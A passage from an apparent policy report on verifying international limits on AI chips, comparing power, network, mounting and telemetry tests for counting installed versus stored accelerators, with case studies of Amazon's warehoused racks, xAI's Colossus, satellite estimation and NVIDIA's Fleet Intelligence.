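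None of these studies tested an operator who was trying to produce a particular meter reading. Meta's case shows that power draw can fail to track useful work for innocent reasons. In a large training job, thousands of chips pause and restart together, and the resulting swings in power draw can strain the grid. Meta fills the pauses with dummy calculations that draw nearly 800 watts per chip, so the meter reading stays steady even when the chips are doing nothing useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that identifying workloads from their power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead inspectors, but suggested that temporary access to the owner's code might make it feasible.

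### How the power test does on the four criteria

The strict power test measures current use better than it measures usable computing. It leaves out the dark rack and counts an idle rack in full. Among the chips it counts, power is a loose guide to output, as shown by the gap between 36% and 97% on fully occupied chips.

Another party could check the test with secured meters on servers or panels. A single meter for the whole building would not be enough, because it cannot distinguish a few busy racks from many idle ones.

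The test does worst on how easily an owner can change the count, since switching a hall off for an occasional inspection loses little computing time. Continuous metering would make the owner lose much more, because a chip would have to stay off for as long as it counted as stored. But metering would not reduce the risk of breakout, since the owner could put all those chips back to work as soon as they decided to break the agreement.

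To give every chip one status, the rule would need to set a minimum time off and specify whether a server on standby counts as off. The variant that requires only a connection to a power supply avoids most of these questions, because connections change less often and an inspector can see them without interpreting readings.

Power may be more useful for limiting what a building can run than for testing whether a chip is installed. A hall with a 14.2-megawatt supply cannot run more than about 7,200 GB300 chips at full load, however many racks it holds. In the earlier breakout example, the party needed up to 99 megawatts to start 50,000 stored chips. Ardestani and colleagues describe electricity as a tighter constraint on AI data centres than chip supply. An agreement could count chips by mounting or position and separately cap the power supplied to each site. The cap would slow breakout without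 making any chip's status depend on whether it is switched on.

### Training across slow links

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips its own copy and different data to train on. After every step, the groups combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. This exchange happens thousands of times and involves a lot of data.

Recent methods exchange data much less often. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares several of them by training a language model on two and four servers. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

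| Method | Steps between exchanges | Data exchanged, two servers | Perplexity, two servers | Perplexity, four servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 200,000 GB | 34.13 | 34.12 |
| DiLoCo | 128 | 94 GB | 35.35 | 33.33 |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 23.6 GB | 36.37 | 35.99 |
| The paper's own method | 128 | 6.7 GB | 35.48 | 35.48 |

With two servers, DiLoCo cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 2,100 and made perplexity 3.6% worse. Exchanging data every 128 steps explains only a factor of 128, so the rest must come from some other difference in the set-up. With four servers, DiLoCo did slightly better than standard training, which suggests that some of the small differences are noise. The experiment still supports the main claim that a large cut in communication need not ruin the model.

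DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, dates from 2023. Each group starts from a shared set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), θ, and trains alone for H steps. Group *i* ends with its own version, θᵢ, and calculates the change:

Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ

The groups then average their changes, use the average to update the shared parameters, and start again. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that in early tests the method matched the perplexity of standard training with up to eight groups, and that it tolerates delays of several seconds at each exchange. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested the finished models on practical tasks, where similar perplexity does not guarantee similar performance.

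Research in 2026 has concentrated on poor connections. In DiLoCo, every group must wait for the shared exchange, so one slow or broken link can delay them all. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces that exchange with partial ones that keep the copies similar but not identical. In its experiments, chips spent much more of their time computing and training coped better with failed connections, while the models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) cites other variants, including one that continues computing during the exchange and one for slow networks between distant sites.

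Chips linked by a slow network spend less time waiting if they exchange data less often. Suppose two racks without a cluster network share a link of one gigabit a second and train a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step leaves the chips waiting 94% of the time, while exchanging after every 128 steps reduces this to 11%. The step time is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any loss in the quality of the model. The bandwidth thresholds in the laws and drafts range from 25 to 300 gigabits a second, so even the lowest is 25 times the speed of this link.

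The experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs. A perplexity in the mid-30s is typical of a small model, and results on two or four servers may not hold for thousands. With more groups, their copies of the model have more opportunity to drift apart. MIRI expects that a secret run spread over many small sites would need tens of thousands of them. An owner with a few large halls would have an easier task, because each hall could use a fast network internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

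### What one server can do alone

Running a trained model needs much less communication than training one. Zand and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on single eight-chip servers. The B200 server produced about 11,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, and the B300 server about 9,000. At about 75 English words per 100 tokens, the B200 server could produce some 700 million words a day with no connection to any other server.

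Even the links inside the server were not essential. One B200 alone produced about 4,100 tokens a second, so eight chips running separate copies could produce roughly 33,000, about three times what the eight produced working together. Linking the chips makes each reply faster but does not necessarily increase total output. The factor of three is approximate because the test used only 150 prompts, which may not have kept all eight chips busy.

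Older hardware can also serve many people. Vercellino and colleagues limited a server with four H100s to 50 conversation requests a second to keep replies under ten seconds. That comes to 4.3 million requests a day.

Llama-3-70B is small by current standards, and larger models need more memory. The eight chips in a B300 server have about 2.3 terabytes in total. At two bytes per parameter, this could hold a model of about a trillion parameters, with little space left for users' requests. Running such a model would require the fast links inside the server but not links to other servers.

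### What the network results do to the fabric test

The cluster-network variant of the fabric test loses most of its justification because an isolated server can run models for large numbers of users, and DiLoCo lets groups of chips train together over links that the rule would probably not count. The variant would still identify the clusters best suited to conventional training, but many of the chips it counted as stored could be in use.

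The interconnect-domain variant works better for training. DiLoCo reduces traffic between groups of chips, but the chips within each group still have to share the work on their copy of the model, and for a large model they need fast links to do this efficiently. A GB300 rack that has power but no cables to other racks could serve as one group, and the domain variant would count it as installed as soon as its chips registered with the fabric. The variant still fails for inference, where eight unlinked chips might produce more text than eight in a domain.

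Restricting bandwidth, which the MIRI draft allows, may still be a useful way to control what chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only enough external bandwidth for text. In the two-rack example, training with an exchange every 128 steps needs an average of about 110 megabits a second. Sending the text from a whole rack needs less than 3 megabits a second, at the speed Zand and colleagues measured and four bytes per token. A limit between these two rates could allow inference and still obstruct training, although compressing each exchange would narrow the gap. The limit would have to be hundreds of times lower than the draft's threshold of 25 gigabits a second.

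## What real sites and company records show

A cap on a site's power supply slows breakout only where power is hard to get, as it already is at some large data centres. In October 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal emails from August, that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was buying finished AI racks that some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run.

### Amazon's racks in warehouses

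AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of NVIDIA GB300 racks through a process it called Early Rack Receipt, and another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. AWS used to take ownership only when a finished rack reached a data centre, but now does so earlier in the supply chain, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*.

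Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no power for them, so the company kept finished racks in intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

The emails give sums of money, which can be roughly converted to chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of servers and network equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. A rack that needs 142 kilowatts would then cost about $3.7 million. At that price, $5 billion buys about 1,350 racks with 97,000 chips, which need about 190 megawatts. One company's deliveries in one month would therefore nearly reach the hypothetical limit of 100,000 installed chips. Each further $3 billion adds about 58,000 chips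 and 115 megawatts.

It is not known how many of these racks went into storage. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* says that the sums are expected receipts, and that there is no public figure for the number of stored servers, their value or how long they wait. IBTimes UK also says that the report does not establish that all the incoming racks are idle.

An Amazon spokesperson defended the practice, telling Business Insider that keeping finished hardware close to where it will be deployed was "best business practice" and that the company had systems for tracking it. Amazon also denied that it lacked an overall deployment plan. It had a commercial reason to buy early, since chief executive Andy Jassy had said that even spending $220 billion in 2026 would not meet customer demand that year.

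The chips in these racks were mounted at a factory, Amazon then took ownership, and power comes last, possibly months later. If mounting counts as installation wherever it happens, an agreement would therefore need a rule for whose total includes the chips before Amazon owns them. Under both the data-hall variant and the power test, the racks in the warehouses count as stored. Once Amazon moved them into its empty floor space, they would be dark racks too, which count as installed under the data-hall variant but not under the power test.

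The industry term "dark GPUs" refers to chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use because of a lack of electricity, an unfinished building or the system's design, according to Singh (2026), in *Explained*. The term therefore does not distinguish between a crate in a warehouse, an unpowered rack in a hall and a running rack that performs badly.

Estimates of the number of dark GPUs are correspondingly rough. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, suggested in September that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry might be in storage or without power, according to Infobae. At Epoch AI's cost per watt, that hardware would need roughly 8 to 12 gigawatts, compared with the 15.1 gigawatts of IT power at the 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Nobody has published a count that could confirm Zitron's figure.

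The evidence for the shortage itself is stronger. Singh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data-centre developers will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need. An AWS executive told his staff that plumbers and electricians are so scarce in west Texas that Amazon will have to build housing for construction workers, who will stay for the two or three years each project takes.

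Such delays would also slow a breakout, but inspectors would get less warning than the delays suggest. Amazon has to wait its turn for a grid connection, whereas a government that had decided to break an agreement could take 190 megawatts from other customers, or from data centres doing less important work.

### The dispute over Colossus

On 2 September 2024, Elon Musk posted that the team at his AI company, xAI, had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s "online" in 122 days at Colossus, the data centre it was building in Memphis, Tennessee (Fortune, 2024). This raised the question of whether the chips could have been running at all.

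Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, had already questioned the site's power supply. He wrote that the site drew only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 of the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the site's chips alone would need at least 70 megawatts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power producer, could deliver 50 megawatts only if xAI signed a pending deal. But xAI had also brought in 14 large mobile generators to power the site.

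In September, the technology news site The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and power capacity. They believed that fewer than half of the chips were operating, largely because of constraints on power or networking equipment. Semafor quoted The Information's suggestion that Musk might be overstating how many chips worked in a single cluster.

At the end of the month, Semafor reported that xAI had reached its milestone, which a summary carried by Binance (2024) describes as having all 100,000 chips online at the same time. But Semafor also mentioned experts' doubts about whether xAI had the energy and the skill to run them together.

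Part of the disagreement was about what "online" meant. Patel was asking how many chips the available power could run, which is close to the power test. The doubt about whether the chips formed a single cluster was about the network, as in the variant of the fabric test. Musk could have meant "online" in either sense, or only that the machines were on.

A site can power far more idle chips than chips at full load. The H100 servers that Vercellino and colleagues measured drew about 105 watts per chip when idle, so 100,000 idle chips would need about 10.5 megawatts, excluding cooling and the network. On the same basis, the 7 megawatts that could run 4,000 chips at full load could power about 67,000 idle ones, all of which would count as installed under the strict power test.

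Later evidence settled most of the dispute but not the original date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site had 35 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024, rising to 139 megawatts and 100,000 H100s on 2 September. The second estimate has the same date as Musk's post and may be based on it, so it is weak confirmation. No meter reading for that week seems to be public.

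Stronger evidence came from parties with their own reasons to be accurate. Epoch AI's sources include a May 2025 disclosure from the electricity provider and a July 2025 permit for gas turbines. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, which it said was more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. As a tenant, Anthropic had good reason to check that the chips it was renting existed and ran.

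Musk's claim was therefore true eventually and may have been true when he made it. That is enough for an investor, but a treaty count depends on how many accelerators were running on a particular day. For early September 2024, the public evidence still does not rule out a figure well below 100,000.

xAI's expansion plans led to similar arguments. In December 2024 the company announced that it would extend the Memphis facility to a million chips, and the head of the city's utility soon warned that this might not be possible, according to Fortune (2025). Musk later announced that a second site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt. A satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only 350 megawatts of cooling, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. xAI had advertised the site as having 550,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At about 2 kilowatts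 a chip, 350 megawatts of cooling would let roughly 175,000 of them run at full load.

By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 megawatts. Musk's announcement again seems to have come before the equipment was in place, and this time outsiders could see that in a photograph.

### Counting chips from outside

Analysts who cannot enter a building infer its contents from the equipment around it. Epoch AI, which has published its method in detail, finds candidate sites through news, company announcements, permits and images, and sometimes recognises a company's usual building design. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

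Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling units matter most to the estimate, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat that the site must remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

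IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get from power to chips, the researchers divide again:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads in this formula cover the other parts of the servers and the network and storage equipment.

A building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

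The second step requires knowing which chips are inside, and images do not show this. Epoch AI usually infers the model from records of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. A wrong guess can distort the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 imply that an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power and a B200 about 2.1, but the B200 does about 2.5 times as much work. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold 72,000 H100s, or 48,000 B200s equal to about 122,000 H100s.

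Amazon's warehouses are a reason to doubt the one-quarter assumption. If racks wait six months for power, a hall that opens in the autumn may contain chips bought in the spring, and more recent purchases may not be in any hall yet.

Most data centres need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and their power, figures that images can't provide. Sites often have enough backup power for their full load, though the largest increasingly have much less. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. The estimates came from different kinds of evidence and ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

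Epoch AI reports that product specifications imply a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. When it could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted the model using the same data, so this range probably understates the method's error. A further analysis found that four in five estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

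Misidentified equipment can cause bigger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed an error that produced a believable number. Standard AWS buildings are also easy to overlook because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

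The share of the world's chips that Epoch AI can place at a known site has risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched its database, 13 US sites accounted for about 15% of the world total, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten also cite. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 45% of deployed computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, so the missing share could be anywhere from 22% to 70%.

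The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies, and notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. A second team therefore could not fully repeat the work from the description alone, which would matter if two governments relied on such estimates and disagreed.

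### What images cannot establish

A satellite image can show that a building could power and cool 50,000 chips, but not whether it contains any. Cooling units arrive on a construction schedule, often before the racks, so a finished but empty hall looks much like a full one. New START faced the same problem because satellites could count silos but not the missiles inside them.

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity at Colossus 1 fell and then recovered in 2025, though the installed chips may not have changed. The estimate was 276,000 H100-equivalents in July. It dropped to 209,000 in September, after an image showed that xAI had removed some chillers while building large cooling towers. In November it returned to 276,000, with only a note that a third substation was expected to power the building that autumn. xAI may have switched off a quarter of its capacity for two months, or it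 may equally have replaced its cooling system without stopping, and no overhead image would show which happened.

Connections to the grid are easier to follow. In the Colossus 1 images, the third substation looked complete in September 2025 but had no link to the building. By February 2026, red cables joined them. The images give an approximate date for the building's connection to a supply, but they don't show the state of any one rack. A site can also run before its substation does, as the mobile generators used in 2024 show.

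Satellite images show even less about networks. Epoch AI defines a data centre as buildings near each other with a common owner or operator, and says they "may or may not be networked together". Fibre between buildings usually runs underground and the cables between racks are indoors, so satellite images can't be used to check either variant of the fabric test.

Thermal cameras come closer to the power test, because cooling equipment is warmer when it is removing heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site has started operating. But a suspicious government can refuse drones access to the airspace, and a building's heat only indicates the total for everything inside. Epoch AI says that even an operating site typically averages only 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

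Paper records can identify individual racks where images cannot. In November 2026, Bloomberg found references to GB300 and GB200 racks at a Shanghai data centre in documents that two companies had submitted to Chinese regulators. US rules require a licence to ship such systems to China. One company had listed a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Bloomberg traced the rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte by entering its serial number in a public warranty database, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

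Seventy-two chips are far too few for a satellite to detect. The rack became known because its owner wanted to borrow against it and had to describe it precisely. A loan document establishes that a rack exists and who claims to own it, but not that it has power. A lender may accept a working machine in a warehouse as readily as one in a data hall.

### How other institutions define "in service"

Accountants, tax officials and statisticians also need to know when equipment comes into use. They have applied their definitions for years, and owners already have reasons to interpret those definitions to suit themselves.

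| Definition | What starts the status | Nearest test | Who checks | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In service" in company accounts | The equipment is ready for its intended use | Power, connection variant | Outside auditors | A late date raises current profit |
| "Placed in service" in US tax rules | It is ready and available for its assigned function | Between mounting and power | The tax authority, often years later | An early date brings the deduction forward |
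| Installed IT power in EU reporting | Computing equipment is in the data centre | Mounting, data-hall variant | Mainly the operator's own report | Staying under the reporting threshold |
| Racks "in use" in Chinese statistics | The data centre is operating | Hall position | Operators and public authorities | Overstating capacity to meet targets |

Companies deduct the cost of equipment from profit gradually over its expected life, as depreciation. Until depreciation starts, they record the equipment in a separate category, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, calls property and equipment "not yet in service". Under the international accounting standard IAS 16, depreciation begins when an asset is in the place and condition it needs to operate as management intends. US companies follow a similar principle.

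A GB300 rack in a warehouse would not normally count as "in service" because it is in the wrong place. The dark rack in the data hall is in the right place but cannot operate, so it probably doesn't count either. Once the rack is connected and working, it stays in service even if the owner leaves it idle, since idleness alone does not stop depreciation under IAS 16. Accountants therefore already use a one-way rule like the one suggested for the fabric test, in which a chip keeps its status from its first start until somebody removes it.

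Companies have an incentive to start depreciating racks late. If a company spreads the cost of $5 billion of racks evenly over five years, it records $1 billion of expense a year, and each month's delay keeps about $83 million out of current expenses. Outside auditors look for this, but they examine samples and focus on errors large enough to mislead investors. A few hundred misdated racks might not be a large enough error at a company of Amazon's size.

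Spending on stored racks shows up immediately in cash flow. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in, which it attributed mainly to purchases of property and equipment. An inspector could treat a growing gap between a company's purchases and its equipment in service as a sign of a possible stockpile, though buildings under construction also widen that gap.

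US tax rules use similar words but create the opposite incentive. Treasury regulations treat equipment as placed in service when it reaches a state of "readiness and availability for a specifically assigned function". Since a 2025 change in the law, companies can deduct the full cost of much new equipment in the year it is placed in service, so they benefit financially from an earlier date.

The examples in the regulations are broader than any of the four tests. They treat equipment as in service if it works but is still being tested for defects, or if it is a spare part that the owner has set aside for a particular machine to avoid losing operating time. A spare compute tray reserved for one rack could therefore be in service for tax purposes while sitting in a warehouse, where the mounting test's data-hall variant would classify it as stored.

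The rule does not clearly settle whether the dark rack counts. In one example in the regulations, a farmer buys working equipment that he cannot practically use until the following year, and it counts from the year he buys it. An owner could argue that a finished rack is like that equipment. The tax authority could answer that a rack without power is one part of an unfinished system. For power stations, officials and courts have considered whether the owner has the permits and control of the plant, has completed critical tests, has connected it to the grid and has begun regular operation. No single factor decides the matter, so this approach would be a poor basis for a treaty count, in which two inspectors must reach the same total.

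The EU's definition serves energy policy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report each year if the power demand of their installed IT equipment is at least 500 kilowatts. Four full GB300 racks would exceed that. Equipment counts towards the threshold simply by being in the data hall rather than in a warehouse, so this definition is the closest of the four to treating mounting in a data hall as installation.

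"Installed" needs careful reading here because the industry also describes halls by the load they could carry. According to SemiAnalysis, data centres are usually classed by the maximum power of their IT equipment, and operators who rent out space lease empty racks at a price per kilowatt. A hall advertised at ten megawatts may therefore contain no servers.

Operators in the EU also report how much energy they use, which can be compared with what their equipment would use at full power. Ten megawatts of equipment running at full power all year would use 87.6 gigawatt-hours. If the operator reports 26 gigawatt-hours, the average load was about 30%. The racks may have been lightly used all year, or they may have run at full power for under four months and been off for the rest. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. The same exemption would defeat the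 purpose of an agreement on AI chips.

China's industry ministry publishes the number of data-centre racks "in use", counted in standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. One GB300 rack equals about 57 standard racks. "In use" appears to describe the data centre rather than each rack, since Chinese planners have set separate targets for how fully the racks are used. If so, a half-empty hall can add all its rack positions to the total, much as START I counted empty silos. Local officials with growth targets have had reason to report high numbers, but a treaty limit would give them reason to report low ones, so past accuracy would not show whether figures reported under the treaty were reliable.

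None of these published totals is a count of installed chips, but the records behind them could help establish one. A large company keeps a ledger of its equipment, usually with the date each item entered service. An owner who recorded a later date to lower a treaty count would also delay the tax deduction. For $5 billion of racks at the federal rate of 21%, the deduction is worth $1.05 billion, and receiving it a year late would cost about $50 million at 5% interest. That is roughly 1% of the racks' price, too little to stop a government that wanted the chips hidden.

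## What remote reporting from chips can establish

Under the telemetry test, the evidence would come from the chips' reports rather than a company's ledger, which contains only what the owner enters. NVIDIA already offers software that collects such reports, and in November 2026 it announced that some customers would have to use it.

### How a chip reports its state

The software, called Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program that the owner installs on each server. The program collects each chip's power draw, temperature and utilisation (how busy it is), along with errors and the state of its NVLink and network connections. It sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud service in near real time. The program cannot change any settings, and NVIDIA has published the code so customers can check what it collects.

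A separate procedure, attestation, checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. It runs once a day or on request:

1. The program asks the chip for measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements digitally, using certificates that it holds and that trace back to NVIDIA.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service.
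4. The service compares them with the values NVIDIA expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

| Reading | What produces it | Signed by the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, firmware and configuration | The chip | Yes, on recent models |
| Power, temperature, utilisation, connections | Monitoring software on the server | Not in NVIDIA's description |
| Location | Software that times messages to distant servers | Only if the method ties the reply to the chip |
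| Condition of the tray | The server's management controller | No, the controller is a separate computer |

A valid signature is good evidence that a particular chip had power and could respond when the program queried it, but it doesn't show how much work the chip was doing. The recipient needs the power and utilisation readings for that, and these come from software on the owner's server.

The management controller could cover some chips that this software misses, such as those in a tray whose operating system has not started. But the controller would be reporting on the chips from outside, so an inspector would still need proof of which chips were in the tray.

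NVIDIA now receives the reports, and the owner can download them or view them on a dashboard. US export officials see the results when they audit the owner. An agreement between states would need a different recipient, such as a joint technical body, which would want the chip's signed measurements as well as a company's statement that they had passed.

### From an optional service to a condition of sale

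When NVIDIA introduced the service in 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. The company stressed that the service was for maintenance and said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in 2026 and is free.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent AI chips to others) outside the United States. Chip owners would use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. The announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out.

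NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, which includes other makers' products. The service shows that routine reporting works for a fleet the size of the hypothetical installed limit, at least when the owners want it to work.

Some sellers will accept reporting in order to get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a US reseller with customers in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval. An agreement could use the same incentive by stopping deliveries to owners whose chips no longer report.

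### Locating a chip by timing its replies

NVIDIA's location feature does not use satellite positioning. It measures how long messages take to travel between the chip's server and NVIDIA's own servers, according to The Decoder's *nvidia develops location tracking for ai chips*, which relayed a Reuters report. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a quick reply sets a maximum distance:

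r = ½ × t × ⅔c

Here r is the maximum distance, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light. A reply that takes one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometres. Several landmarks, which are servers in known places, each define a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the method on rented machines. For a machine with an NVIDIA B200, they used 169 devices from a public measurement network and discarded one device whose result was physically impossible. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of it. Together, the remaining 168 devices placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried.

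For a machine with an older V100, the error rose to 270 kilometres because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. In a weaker version of the test, a machine timed its own messages to 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle was 3,168 kilometres. For a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, this version ruled out places such as Sydney and New York but did not rule out Reykjavik.

These results are encouraging for checking which country a chip is in, but the trial was small and nobody was trying to defeat it. The false locations in the Sofia test were mostly on other continents, so they were easy to reject. The timed replies in the B200 test came from the server's network port, so the researchers needed separate evidence of which chip the server contained.

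More landmarks would improve accuracy. Research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres).

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply is evidence that the chip is near. The owner can delay a reply, so a slow one is not evidence that the chip is far away.

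None of this distinguishes installed chips from stored ones. A location error of 32 kilometres is too large to tell a data hall from a warehouse in the same city, and an unpowered chip in the warehouse cannot respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates timing checks as highly effective for export controls but acknowledges that they provide little information during shipping and warehousing. Location can show which country's total should include a running chip, which matters when a company in one country owns chips in another.

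### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of checking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It was still not law in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

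The bill does not necessarily require chips to report anything, because the committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. Timed location checks are another option. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the bill became law to require it. Rehman objects that owners might be able to predict periodic audits and prepare for them.

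There is now less dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account easier to believe.

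A related bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported that the Senate had passed the bill, which still needed House approval.

Neither bill would produce a count of installed chips. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect chips that have gone to the wrong country, so a rack stored in an approved warehouse satisfies it as well as a running rack does. It also covers only exports, while an agreement between countries would have to cover chips inside the United States too.

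### When a chip stops reporting

A missing report can have several causes, and whether a default gives the right count depends on which one it is.

| Why no report arrives | Can the chip compute? | Counted as stored | Counted as installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in a warehouse | Not there | Correct | Too high |
| It has failed or is under repair | No | Roughly correct | Too high |
| It works on an isolated network | Yes | Too low | Correct |
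| The reporting software or link has failed | Yes | Too low | Correct |
| The owner refuses to report | Probably | Too low | Probably correct |

If chips that stop reporting count as stored, owners benefit whenever reporting fails. Suppose an owner has 150,000 running chips under the earlier limits of 100,000 installed and 50,000 stored. If 50,000 of them stop reporting, the owner appears to comply with both limits while still running all 150,000. The two limits then act as a single limit of 150,000 running chips. Even an honest owner would have little reason to repair a broken reporting link quickly.

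Counting silent chips as installed removes that advantage but burdens owners whose chips really are in storage. Amazon's early racks, for example, could use up most of the installed limit before any of them had power. To have them counted as stored instead, Amazon would need to show that they were in storage, perhaps by letting inspectors seal the warehouse. Owners would therefore want to declare their stores and invite inspection, though some might be more tempted to keep chips off the register.

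Under this second default, chips count as installed whether or not they report, so their status depends on the seal or inspection that proves storage rather than on telemetry. New START treated bombers in much the same way, counting them as deployed by default.

Reports would still save inspectors work. If 95,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips report every day, inspectors can concentrate on the other 5,000. They could ask the owner to start a sample of the chips that are supposed to be in storage at short notice and have each one sign a reply. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar check for exports, in which officials would ask owners to return randomly chosen chips. Starting the sample would prove that those chips existed and worked, though it would require temporary power and cooling.

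An agreement needs a separate rule for refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that it could presume that a party that refuses has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. Applying either rule after a single missed report would be too harsh, because networks fail often. Giving the party a deadline to restore the reports or admit an inspector would separate most faults from deliberate refusal, and the chip could still count as installed until then.

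### What "telemetry" meant in New START

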